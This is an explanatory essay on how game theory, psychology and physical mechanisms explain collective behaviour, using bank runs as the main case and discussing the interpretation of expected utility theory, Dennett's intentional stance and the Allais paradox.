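# Explaining and advising on collective behaviour: formal rationality models, psychology and physical mechanism

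## One bank run, three explanations

Collective behaviour is an outcome that many agents produce together, often without any of them intending it. Examples include bank runs, crowd crushes, market prices and arms races. The agents may be people, firms, states or AI systems. Economists and decision theorists explain such outcomes with formal rationality models, which assign each agent numbers for how much it values each possible outcome and how likely it thinks each one is, then derive its choices from those numbers. Psychologists look for what the participants believed, wanted and felt. Other explanations describe only parts and how they act on one another, without mentioning minds. All three kinds of explanation can be true of the same event. But people want explanations in order to understand what happened, to predict what will happen or to decide what to do. It is far from obvious that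 one kind is best for all three purposes, so the question is which kind serves which purpose.

A bank run is a good first case because researchers have studied it using all three approaches. In a run, depositors rush to withdraw their money because they fear the bank will fail. A bank keeps only part of its deposits as cash and lends out the rest for months or years, so it cannot pay everyone at once, even if every borrower will eventually repay.

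### The run as a game

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 in a small bank. If both wait until the loans come due, each gets 120. If both withdraw now, the bank has to sell its loans at a loss and each gets 70. If only one withdraws now, that person gets 100 and the other gets 40. In the table, Ana's amount comes first.

| | Ben waits | Ben withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana waits** | 120, 120 | 40, 100 |
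| **Ana withdraws** | 100, 40 | 70, 70 |

This is a game in the technical sense because the best choice for each player, Ana or Ben, depends on what the other does. A strategy is a player's plan of action, here "wait" or "withdraw". The numbers in the cells are payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a payoff as the number that a player's utility function gives to an outcome, and a utility function as a way of putting the player's preferences on a numerical scale. The table simplifies by using money as utility, although losing the last 40 may hurt a player far more than gaining an extra 20 pleases them.

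A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Ana and Ben are in equilibrium if both wait, because Ana would get 100 instead of 120 by switching alone. They are also in equilibrium if both withdraw, because Ana would get 40 instead of 70 by switching alone. Both prefer the equilibrium in which they wait, but neither can end a run alone.

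Ana is usually unsure what Ben will do. Her expected utility from an action is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in 1944, set out the axioms under which an agent's preferences fit this kind of calculation. If Ana thinks that Ben will wait with probability 0.8, waiting is worth 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 40 = 104 to her and withdrawing is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94. At a probability of 0.5 the figures are 80 and 85, so she should withdraw. The two actions are worth the same at 0.6. A modest loss of confidence in Ben can therefore be enough to make a sensible depositor withdraw, even with no news about the bank.

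*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gave this idea its standard form. In its model, the bank invests in projects that return R per unit invested, where R is more than 1, if it holds them to the end, and only 1 if it stops them halfway. Some depositors discover halfway that they need their money at once. The bank insures everybody against this risk by promising r per unit deposited, a little more than 1, to anyone who withdraws early. If a fraction f of deposits is withdrawn early, those who wait share what remains and get R(1 − rf)/(1 − f) per unit.

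Suppose the projects return R = 1.5 at maturity, the bank promises r = 1.1 to anyone who withdraws early, and a quarter of the depositors need cash early. If only they withdraw, waiting pays 1.45, well above the 1.1 from withdrawing. Once more than about 73 percent withdraw, waiting pays less than 1.1, so even people who don't need cash do better by withdrawing, although the projects are sound. If the bank promised only r = 1, there would be no runs, but depositors would be no better off than if they had held the projects themselves.

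*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) uses a simple model to review how often healthy American banks have failed this way. A bank with deposits of 100, cash of 20 and loans of 90 must raise 80 from its loans to repay all its depositors. If the loans return 0.95 per unit, they yield 85.5 and the bank can pay. But if a run forces the bank into receivership, and that costs a fifth of the loans' value, they yield 68.4, which is too little to repay depositors. A self-fulfilling run is possible for this bank when the loans return between about 0.89 and 1.11 per unit. Below that range the bank is insolvent with or without a run, and above it depositors have no reason to join one.

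Correia and colleagues use what receivers recovered from national banks that failed between 1865 and 1934 to estimate how often runs brought down solvent banks. On average, the assets covered only 75 percent of the debts. If failure itself destroyed no value, runs on solvent banks account for 8 percent of failures before federal deposit insurance; if failure destroyed a fifth of a bank's value, they account for 22 percent. The researchers regard both assumptions as extreme. Strong banks did suffer runs, but they rarely failed afterwards. The two-equilibria story explains how a run on a sound bank is possible, but it is a poor general account of why banks fail.

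### Fear, rumour and trust

Diamond and Dybvig leave open what makes depositors expect a run. It could be a bad earnings report, a run at another bank or even sunspots. A psychological explanation has to start with who came to believe what, and why.

On 13 March 2001, the largest cooperative bank in the Indian state of Gujarat stopped repaying depositors after a fraud. A smaller cooperative bank in the same city then faced a run, although its exposure to the failed bank was 0.001 percent of its assets and no newspaper had written about it. For *Understanding Bank Runs* (2012), Iyer and Puri obtained the smaller bank's minute-by-minute records. Of the bank's 10,691 depositors with savings or current accounts, 307 withdrew more than three quarters of their balance within three days.

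Whether depositors ran depended on more than the money at stake. Those with older accounts were less likely to run, and so were those whose household had a loan from the bank. Households that had already repaid their loans also ran less, so the chance to set deposits off against debts can't be the whole explanation. Households that first borrowed after the crisis did not clearly differ from other depositors, which suggests that borrowers weren't simply a different sort of people. In a survey, depositors named trust in the bank as the most important factor in their decision.

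Depositors were also more likely to withdraw when more people in their circle of acquaintances had already done so. The records show some of these acquaintances because a customer needed an introduction from an existing one to open an account. When members of one circle ran, they stood next to each other in the queue in about 35 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 6 percent expected if they had arrived independently.

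The records do not show whether fear drove this run. A man who sees his neighbour in the queue may be frightened, or he may calmly lower his estimate of the probability that the others will wait, from 0.8 to 0.5. A later run gives some reason for caution about explaining runs by contagious emotion. In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter during the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Banks that had already been much discussed there lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value than other banks, and bursts of attention predicted further losses within hours. Negative sentiment in the tweets did not amplify the risk. Attention alone could cause such losses by making each depositor aware that all the others were looking at the same bank.

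### Cash, speed and links

The same run can be described without considering what anybody thought. The bank has a stock of cash, depositors withdraw it at some rate, and the bank closes when the cash is gone. A bank with 20 units of cash and withdrawals of 2 units an hour lasts ten hours. The Indian bank had no cash machines or electronic banking, so depositors had to stand in line to get cash immediately. The 307 withdrawals came at an average of one every three minutes.

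This description should also include inertia. Correia and colleagues add "sleepy" depositors, who never withdraw, to their model. If sleepy depositors own 80 of the 100 in deposits and the bank holds 20 in cash, it can repay all the others. It can therefore stay open whatever they believe, even when it is insolvent.

Iyer and Puri used a method from epidemiology to estimate the probability that one contact with someone who has run "infects" a depositor. The probability was 3.6 percent for contacts in the circle of introductions and 6.1 percent for contacts in the neighbourhood. The chance of running was 2.8 percent for a depositor with no contacts who had run. These figures can help a central bank project how a run will spread, but they don't help it decide what to tell the public, because they don't distinguish between contacts who passed on panic, a false rumour or sound information.

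### Three remedies

If the run is a bad equilibrium, the natural remedy is to change the payoffs. Suppose the government guarantees Ana and Ben at least 100 each, whatever happens.

| | Ben waits | Ben withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana waits** | 120, 120 | 100, 100 |
| **Ana withdraws** | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |

The insurer pays 60 if either depositor withdraws and nothing if both wait. Waiting is now never worse than withdrawing, and it is better if there is any chance that Ben waits. Both withdrawing is still a Nash equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to withdraw gets 100 either way. A guarantee of 101 to anyone who waits would remove that equilibrium. Diamond and Dybvig's own scheme, a government guarantee financed by taxes, makes waiting strictly better for everyone who does not need cash, whatever the others do. When the bank knows how many people will need cash, the guarantee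 prevents the run and the government never has to raise the tax.

The number of countries with explicit deposit insurance rose from 20 when the article appeared to 87 two decades later, according to a Cato Institute essay on the model. Correia and colleagues report that in the decades before federal insurance, failing banks in the United States lost on average 14 percent of their deposits just before failure. They have lost about 2 percent since.

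In Gujarat, insurance worked only in part. Depositors above the insured limit of 100,000 rupees (about $2,500) were the most likely to run, but below the limit, people with larger balances still ran more than people with smaller ones. Indian depositors had reason to expect long delays before the insurer paid, and the matrix shows how delay can make the run a full equilibrium again. If Ana values late money at a tenth less, waiting while Ben withdraws is worth 94 to her (40 from the bank and a late 60), and withdrawing alongside him is worth 97 (70 at once and a late 30). However, she now withdraws only if she puts the chance of Ben's waiting below about 0.13, compared with 0.6 without insurance.

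Insurance also has a drawback that the matrix leaves out. Diamond and Dybvig warned that managers who can choose their bank's risks may choose worse ones once depositors stop caring. Correia and colleagues give an example from before federal insurance, when banks in some American states had partial cover. These banks lent heavily in the farm boom of the First World War while cutting their cash and capital, and failed in large numbers when crop prices fell.

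If the trouble lies in what depositors believe about one another, letting them talk may be enough. Kinateder, Kiss and Pintér (2020), in *Would depositors pay to show that they do not withdraw?*, let depositors pay to tell those who decide after them that they are leaving their money in. In theory, this option prevents the run even if nobody uses it. In the small example, suppose Ana decides first and an announcement costs her 5. If she announces, Ben will wait and she ends up with 115, more than the 100 she could get by withdrawing. Ben can work this out, so he can infer that she has stayed even when he hears nothing. This is a lot of reasoning to expect of Ben. Before deposit insurance, banks sent a simpler message by having truckloads of cash delivered in view of the queue.

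The physical account supports limiting withdrawals. A cap that halves the outflow makes the cash last twice as long, which gives more time to borrow, collect on loans or find out whether the bank is sound. American clearing houses, which were local associations of banks, used the time during suspensions to have examiners audit the distressed banks and reopen those they judged solvent. In Gujarat the central bank limited the failed bank's payments to 1,000 rupees per account, about $25.

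Diamond and Dybvig also recommend suspending payments, but for a different reason. In the example with R = 1.5 and r = 1.1, suppose the bank announces that it will stop paying once half of all deposits have been withdrawn. Those who wait are then sure of at least 1.35, so nobody has a motive to run and the bank never has to use the rule. On the strategic account, an announced limit can therefore prevent a run before it starts, provided that depositors know of it and believe it, whereas on the physical account a limit has no effect until the bank imposes it. On either account, a limit set too low hurts those who really need their money, and a bank that cannot tell in advance how many of them there will be cannot set the limit perfectly.

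### Explaining, predicting and advising

A good explanation may not be much use for prediction. The two-equilibrium model explains how sensible people end up in a queue none of them wanted, but the same payoff matrix is equally consistent with no run. Some theorists address this by assuming that each depositor has slightly different private information about the bank, which leaves a single threshold for the bank's condition, below which everyone runs. In practice, bank failures can be forecast without modelling depositors' reasoning. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) finds that simple accounting figures from published statements predict failures well, in data going back to 1863.

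A successful game-theoretic explanation also does not show that anyone thought like a game theorist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists treat game theory as mathematics for summarising consistent choices, while others treat it as an account of how people reason strategically. The lecture notes *Decision Theory Is Agnostic about Processes* give the example of bowerbirds, which can guard their own nests or raid their neighbours'. The birds face the same kind of game as firms setting prices, but this does not show that birds and firms decide in the same way.

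Advice also requires an aim and knowledge of what would happen if somebody acted differently. Decision theorists distinguish three kinds of claim. A descriptive claim is about how agents do choose, such as the claim that about 3 percent of the Indian bank's savings and current account holders withdrew most of the money in their accounts. A normative claim is about how an ideally rational agent would choose. For example, given the first matrix, Ana should withdraw if she thinks the chance that Ben will wait is below 0.6. A prescriptive claim is about what advice helps a real person choose better. The real Ana has thousands of fellow depositors and no trustworthy probability for what any of them will do, so telling her to compare expected utilities is of little use. It would help her more to advise keeping less than the insured limit in any one bank and finding out how quickly the insurer pays.

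## What "mentalistic" and "mechanistic" mean

Suppose Ana withdraws her 100. An economist can find utilities and a probability that fit her choice, but the resulting explanation may be about neither her mind nor a mechanism. On the mentalist reading, the numbers describe real states of Ana's mind, namely how much she wants each outcome and how firmly she believes that Ben will wait. On the behaviourist reading, they only summarise choices, so "Ana prefers 70 to 40" means that she takes the 70 when she can have either. The numbers can also describe the product of a process. Natural selection could have produced the bowerbirds' strategies, and habit or imitation might produce those of depositors.

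The simple contrast between minds and mechanisms leaves out behaviourists, who make no claim about either. This omission is serious because the behaviourist reading is still common in economics.

### Preferences and electrons

In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend the mentalist reading with an argument from three premises. The first is that the best theories of economic decision-making are committed to preferences and beliefs. A theory is committed, in their sense, to whatever must exist for the theory to be true on its intended interpretation. Particle physics was committed to the Higgs boson in this way long before anyone detected one. Theories of choice always contain something that plays the role of preference or belief.

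The second premise is that researchers in any normal science treat the things their best theories are committed to as real, at least provisionally, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Physicists, for example, see only the trail of condensed vapour that an electron leaves in a cloud chamber, yet few people doubt that electrons exist. The third premise is that economics is a normal science. It follows that preferences and beliefs are real, on the same provisional terms as electrons.

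Something real might play the role of a preference without being mental. Dietrich and List reply that playing this role is at least a good sign of being a mental state, since beliefs and preferences represent the world and motivate action. They don't claim that every feature of the utility numbers is real. Doubling all of Ana's utilities wouldn't change her choices, and most economists think there is no fact about which scale is right.

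The first premise is the easiest to resist. A behaviourist can agree that every model of choice contains a preference relation and add that it stands for a pattern in what people choose. Dietrich and List concede that where a person's choices fit exactly one ranking, the dispute is mainly metaphysical. Their case is stronger where more than one explanation fits the choices, as in an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A man who always takes the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one at a dinner party, and takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples fits this behaviour. He may be following a rule of politeness, or he may want his hosts to like him. Both explanations fit what he does at the table, but the reasons he would give if he answered honestly depend on which is true. His behaviour might also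 differ once his hosts have left the room, when a man who only wants to be liked may take the large apple.

### Choices as the only evidence

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, argue that economists should test their theories only against choices. Their main target is neuroeconomics, which uses brain measurements to study economic decisions. They accept that psychology can inspire new models, but argue that once a finding about the brain has led to a new theory, the finding no longer matters. Economists can test the theory by observing choices if it makes new predictions about them, and if it makes none, the change to the old theory is empty. On their view, for example, a person's aversion to risk shows in the risks they take, and no medical examination could measure it.

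The sensible part of this view, as Econlib (2006) put it, is that results about different things cannot contradict each other. A study of cats can't refute a theorem about prime numbers. But beliefs and choices may be too closely related for this argument to apply to them.

A blog post, *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), gives a counterexample from finance. Economists often model the price of an asset as p = E[mx], where x is what the asset will pay, m is the value investors put on an extra unit of money when the payment arrives, and E is the average weighted by the investors' probabilities. Suppose a share will pay 120 in a boom and 80 in a slump. Two very different groups of investors would set the same price for it.

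| | Chance of a boom | Value of a unit of money in a boom | Value of a unit of money in a slump | Price of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pessimistic investors** | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| **Cautious investors** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 90 |

The pessimists think a slump is likely, while the cautious investors think it is no more likely than a boom but would badly need the money if it came. Both groups would agree on the price of every asset whose payment depends only on whether there is a boom or a slump, so we couldn't distinguish them by looking at prices in this market, but we could by asking them how probable a slump is. Economists disagree in a similar way about why stock market returns are slightly predictable over long periods. Some cite changes in investors' aversion to risk, and others cite irrational expectations.

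Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that if survey replies help to predict prices, the new theory has passed a test on choices. But an economist who refused to look at anything except choices would not have had the survey. Dietrich and List argue more generally that the evidence for a theory differs from its content. For example, archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived.

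Few economists accepted all of Gul and Pesendorfer's position. Ross (2022), in *Economics is converging with sociology but not with psychology*, knows of no prominent theorist who fully agreed with them in print. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that even standard economics does not meet their criterion, because part of its content cannot be revealed by any general choice procedure.

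### Twelve apples

A better argument for the behaviourist reading starts from sympathy with everyday psychology, which philosophers call folk psychology. Folk psychology explains an action by a desire and a belief. For example, a woman drinks from the mug because she wants coffee and believes there is coffee in it. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that people who want such explanations should still read the preferences in decision theory as summaries of choice.

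Her reason is that the desires in everyday explanations are much less specific than the preferences in decision theory. In an everyday explanation the woman wants coffee, but a decision theorist needs to specify her preference for having coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't late, with enough left for her flatmate, and so on for everything else that could affect her choice. It is hard to believe that she has a separate attitude to each of these situations, particularly if she reached for the mug without thinking.

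Sen's dinner guest illustrates the problem. A theorist can restore a consistent ranking by redescribing the guest's options, so that "the medium apple when a large one is available" and "the medium apple when it is the largest" count as different options. Three apples can be offered in seven combinations, and each apple appears in four of them, so the guest now has twelve options to rank instead of three. Yet the natural explanation is just that he likes apples and doesn't want to seem greedy. On Thoma's view, the ranking helps an observer see which features of the situation matter to the guest and then infer the coarse desires that explain his behaviour.

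The behaviourist reading also lets economists apply one theory to many kinds of chooser, whether they act from habit, impulse or long deliberation. Researchers have successfully applied decision theory even to rats and pigeons. Thoma does keep one mental element, which is that the analyst must describe the options as the agent understands them. If Ana has never heard of deposit insurance, a model in which she knowingly chooses between insured accounts will make her look inconsistent.

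Dietrich and List could reply that all scientific models simplify, as a model of a planet does when it omits mountains. But a complete ranking of twelve apples adds attitudes that the guest may never have formed, rather than omitting detail. Thoma's argument therefore weakens the case for treating a whole utility function as a description of the mind, although it doesn't undermine explaining what people do by their ordinary beliefs and desires.

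### What the theory can justify

The choice of reading also affects advice. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) prefers the mentalist reading for describing how people choose, but argues that normative decision theory requires the behaviourist one.

Suppose, for example, that a scientist could measure satisfaction directly, and that Eva would get 10 from a holiday abroad, 4 from a weekend at the coast and 0 from staying at home. She can have the weekend for certain or toss a coin for the holiday, staying at home if she loses. She takes the weekend, although the toss offers an average satisfaction of 5. This choice alone doesn't violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which only require her preferences between gambles to be consistent. If she finds the weekend exactly as good as a 60 percent chance of the holiday and a 40 percent chance of staying at home, the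 theorem gives the holiday a utility of 1, staying at home 0 and the weekend 0.6. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5, so she maximised expected utility by taking the weekend.

On the behaviourist reading, "maximise expected utility" means "keep your preferences consistent", and whatever justifies the axioms justifies the advice. If utility is instead a quantity of satisfaction in Eva's mind, the advice still needs an argument for why she should maximise her average satisfaction rather than avoid risk.

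This limits the advice a behaviourist can give. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, describes the objection that a theory of revealed preference cannot restrict choice in new situations. If Ana has never been through a bank run, her past choices may not determine what she prefers in one. Whatever she does then counts as what she prefers.

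Gul and Pesendorfer see the restraint as a virtue. They think economists should take people's preferences as given and judge institutions by how well they serve those preferences, and that an economist who recommends that people change their preferences has become an activist. But choices alone don't settle how to judge an institution. *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* points out that if a policy helps Ana and harms Ben, the economist must still decide how to weigh her gain against his loss.

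### The Martians and the trader

Some neuroeconomists hope to replace talk of beliefs and preferences with descriptions of the brain. Dietrich and List reject this as firmly as they reject behaviourism. They accept that the physical facts determine all the others, so that no two worlds could be physically identical and differ in what people believe, but they deny that the physical description therefore gives the best explanation. When a cat appears in the kitchen at dinner time, its owner can explain that it wants food and believes there is food there. If the smell of food starts coming from the living room, the owner can immediately predict that the cat will go there instead. Someone who had traced the cat's nerve impulses would have to start again. In Dietrich and List's view, Gul and Pesendorfer make a good case for a "brainless economics", but mistake it for a case against explaining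 behaviour by mental states.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known version of this argument. In his terms, people take the intentional stance when they predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They take this stance towards each other, chess computers and now language models. The alternatives are the design stance, which relies on what a system is built to do, and the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics.

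In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagined Martians who could predict the movement of every particle on Earth. When a stockbroker orders shares by telephone, they foresee each movement of his fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords. But the market would have reacted the same way if he had used different words or if another broker had placed the order. Even though all their predictions were correct, Martians who didn't notice this would have missed something about the world that a human notices just by knowing that the broker wants to buy.

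A useful description can still be false. Sailors navigated for centuries by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. The method works even though there is no such sphere. Perhaps "the trader wants to buy" is also a convenient fiction.

Dennett replied in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full list. Take a strip of 1,000 squares that alternates between ten black and ten white, except for ten squares in the wrong colour. A full list takes 1,000 binary digits. Stating the rule and the positions of the ten errors takes little more than 100, because each position needs about ten digits. The saving is a fact about the strip, whether or not anybody has noticed the pattern. Describing what people do in terms of beliefs and desires allows a similar saving, with errors wherever people behave irrationally.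 Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, and that there may be no deeper fact that settles which of them is right.

This is a good answer to the charge of fiction, but it doesn't show that a desire is a cause inside the trader's head. Ross, who follows Dennett, concludes that minds are social constructs people use to coordinate with one another, not hidden internal causes of behaviour. Dietrich and List also cite Dennett, in support of the view that beliefs and preferences explain behaviour. To show that a belief is a cause as well as part of a pattern, one has to ask what would happen if it changed and everything else stayed the same. If changing only the trader's belief about the company's profits, for example with a false report, would have stopped him from buying, then that belief made a difference. On the interventionist account of causation,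 that is enough to make it a cause, whatever it consists of in the brain.

### Three uses of "mechanism"

A mechanism, in the most familiar sense, is a physical process, such as the firing of nerve cells or the emptying of a bank's till. Social scientists use the word more broadly. Ylikoski, in *Micro, Macro, and Mechanisms*, describes a mechanism as the parts of a causal process, organised so that together they produce some effect. On this description, the parts can be people with beliefs and desires.

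The sociologist Peter Hedström builds his mechanisms from such people. He and Richard Swedberg distinguished three steps, which fit the bank run in Gujarat well. First, a situation shapes what individuals believe and want, as when depositors see a queue and lose confidence. They then act on those beliefs by joining the queue. Finally, their combined actions affect the whole bank, which may run out of cash although each depositor only wanted to save their own money. The political theorist Jon Elster used "mechanism" for recurring causal patterns that can be recognised afterwards but rarely predicted. For example, one child of an alcoholic parent starts to drink and another never touches alcohol, and the parent's drinking may be the reason in both cases.

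The word can also refer to the steps by which one person reaches a decision. Ana might multiply payoffs by probabilities, or she might follow the rule "if three neighbours have left, leave". A model can predict her choice correctly and still be wrong about these steps. Many rational choice theorists accept this, but Ylikoski argues that an explanation that cites beliefs and goals works only if the agents really have them. He also rejects the view, which he finds among rational choice theorists, that an explanation is complete once it reaches individuals' reasons. The way people process information can explain those reasons.

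From here on, a mechanistic explanation cites parts, their states and their interactions without relying on beliefs or desires. A mentalistic explanation cites beliefs, desires, emotions or reasoning as real causes. Hedström's account of a run and a step-by-step account of Ana's reasoning are therefore both mentalistic, although their authors would call them mechanisms. The term "social mechanism" still has Hedström's broader sense.

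Carl Craver and Anna Alexandrova argued in *No Revolution Necessary* (2008) that economists should look for mechanisms, including those in the brain. They opposed both the hope that neuroscience would replace economics and the wish to keep economics separate from it. Knowing a mechanism can show when a regularity will break down. For example, an economist who knows that the depositors in Gujarat queued in view of their neighbours will hesitate to apply the Indian figures for contagion to a bank whose customers withdraw by telephone, but the figures alone give no reason to hesitate.

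This argument is more convincing for social and psychological mechanisms than for neural ones. The 2015 blog post credited psychology with modest but real contributions to finance, for instance on the limits of attention, but its author could think of hardly any successful ones from neuroscience. Neuroscience was a young field then, so this doesn't show that brain research can never help.

### A thermostat, an ant colony and a company

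A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when the room gets colder. One could say that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is too cold, or give it a utility function that falls as the temperature moves away from 20. On the behaviourist reading, this function correctly summarises what the thermostat does. But a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a circuit explains the same behaviour, and also explains why the heating stays off when the contact is dirty. Engineers don't need preferences in their best theory of thermostats, so Dietrich and List's argument doesn't apply to them. Dennett, by contrast, saw no sharp line between a thermostat and systems that really have beliefs, only a gradual increase in how useful it is to treat a system as if it had them.

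An ant colony often settles on the shorter of two paths to food. Ants leave a scent as they walk and tend to follow the stronger scent. If a round trip takes one minute on the short path and two on the long one, an ant on the short path marks it twice as often, so more ants follow it. "The colony prefers the short path" is a fair summary of the result, but the explanation uses only the ants' response to scent, so it is mechanistic even if individual ants have something like desires.

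Companies are harder cases, partly because it is disputed whether a group can have preferences of its own, and partly because the same behaviour can have either kind of explanation. Suppose that nearly all the bakeries in a city charge the price that earns them the most. Their managers may have studied costs and customers and chosen that price, which would be a mentalistic explanation. Or each bakery may have kept whatever price its founder happened to pick, while those with bad prices closed. This second explanation is mechanistic because the beliefs and desires of the people in the bakeries play no part in it. The same utility function summarises the prices in both cases. But if the cost of flour doubled overnight, managers who calculate could change their prices the next morning, whereas selection would change the prices in the city only as bakeries failed.

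## Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility as a description of people and groups

A utility function can summarise the behaviour of a thermostat, a baker or a whole city of bakeries, but only if the behaviour meets certain consistency conditions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out these conditions for choices between lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one prize.

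A ≾ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A, and A ~ B means that the agent finds them equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise. The four axioms are as follows.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | A ≾ B or B ≾ A |
| **Transitivity** | If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. | If A ≾ B and B ≾ C, then A ≾ C |
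| **Continuity** | Some gamble between a worse and a better lottery is exactly as good as one that lies between them. | If A ≾ B ≾ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 |
| **Independence** | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. | A ≾ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≾ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p above 0 |

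According to the theorem, an agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u, which gives each outcome a number.

Eva's example shows how the axioms produce this result. She found the weekend at the coast exactly as good as a 60 percent chance of the holiday abroad. Now she is offered a 50 percent chance of the weekend, and otherwise she stays at home. By independence, replacing the weekend with the gamble she finds equally good doesn't change the value of the offer to her, so it is as good as a 30 percent chance of the holiday. She should therefore prefer the offer to a 25 percent chance of the holiday. Her one answer about the weekend determines her choice between any two lotteries over these three outcomes.

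The function is unique up to positive linear transformation, so multiplying all of Eva's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the preferences they describe. Utilities of 0 for home, 0.6 for the weekend and 1 for the holiday describe the same preferences as 10, 40 and 60. On both scales, the difference between home and the weekend is one and a half times the difference between the weekend and the holiday. But it is meaningless to call the holiday six times as good as staying home, because that is true only on the second scale. Eva's utilities also can't be compared with anyone else's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out, two people can have identical preferences over lotteries even if one finds the best outcome wonderful and the other finds it barely tolerable.

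The theorem does not specify how Eva decides or where her preferences come from, and they needn't be selfish. It describes only what follows if an agent obeys the axioms, so it gives no reason to believe that any actual person or group does. It applies to known probabilities, such as those in roulette. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the approach to cases like the bank run, where nobody tells Ana how likely Ben is to wait, by using a longer list of axioms to derive utilities and subjective probabilities together.

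Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, object to equating these axioms with rationality, as many people do. They argue that expected utility is only one small class of models of rational choice, and that parts of the theory of markets do not require even completeness and transitivity. Each axiom has its critics. A person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to live to sixty, which would violate completeness. People who say they would not accept any risk of death for $10 seem to violate continuity, although the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note. Independence has been the most problematic axiom in experiments.

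### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two pairs of gambles in which many people make choices that no utility function can fit. The table shows them as draws from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gamble 1** | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Gamble 2** | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| **Gamble 3** | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
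| **Gamble 4** | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because they don't want to risk a certain million. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, 17 of 29 subjects chose this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017).

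The theorem allows us to set the utility of $0 at 0. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 then requires u($1 million) > 0.89 u($1 million) + 0.10 u($5 million), so $5 million must be worth less than 1.1 times as much as $1 million. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires 0.10 u($5 million) > 0.11 u($1 million), so $5 million must be worth more than 1.1 times as much. Ordinary aversion to risk can't explain both preferences, because it only changes how much more the larger prize is worth. Together, the preferences violate the independence axiom. Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble one takes, so under independence they should not affect the choice, and without them the two pairs are identical.

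Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, can accommodate these choices. It holds that people judge gains and losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and weight outcomes by something other than their exact probabilities. In the theory's later version, the weights depend on the probability of winning at least a given amount. Suppose a chance of 0.10 has a weight of 0.19, a chance of 0.11 a weight of 0.20 and a chance of 0.99 a weight of only 0.91. If $1 million has a value of 1 and $5 million a value of 1.2, then Gamble 1 is worth 1 and Gamble 2 is worth 0.19 × 1.2 + (0.91 − 0.19) × 1, or about 0.95. Gamble 3 is worth 0.20 and Gamble 4 about 0.23. The theory therefore predicts both common choices, because going from certainty to 99 percent lowers the weight by 0.09, while going from 11 to 10 percent lowers it by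 only 0.01.

A much larger study, *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri and colleagues, 2020), gave Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94 percent of the questions, although the effects were often weaker than in the original study. The evidence on the Allais choices is more mixed. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) pooled earlier experiments and found that the Allais pattern was most likely with large hypothetical prizes and a middle prize close to the top one. Under some other conditions the pattern tended to reverse.

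Prospect theory also has limits. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and used neural networks to search for the best version of each theory. Prospect theory predicted the choices better than expected utility did. But in the most accurate models, how people valued a gamble could depend on the other gamble on offer, which neither theory permits. If these models are right, people don't use one fixed scale of value for every choice.

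### Does everything maximise something?

One can reconcile expected utility with the Allais choices by describing the outcomes more finely, as with the dinner guest's apples. Someone who wins nothing in Gamble 2 has given up a certain million, so one can call that outcome "$0 with bitter regret" and give it a lower utility than plain $0. Gambles 1 and 2 then no longer match Gambles 3 and 4 when tickets 12–100 are ignored, so the common choices are consistent with independence.

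But the same trick works for any behaviour. If a man buys a coat, sells it at a loss and buys it back, he counts as maximising a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which he does exactly that and 0 to every other history. Critics conclude that the theory is empty because it rules out no behaviour.

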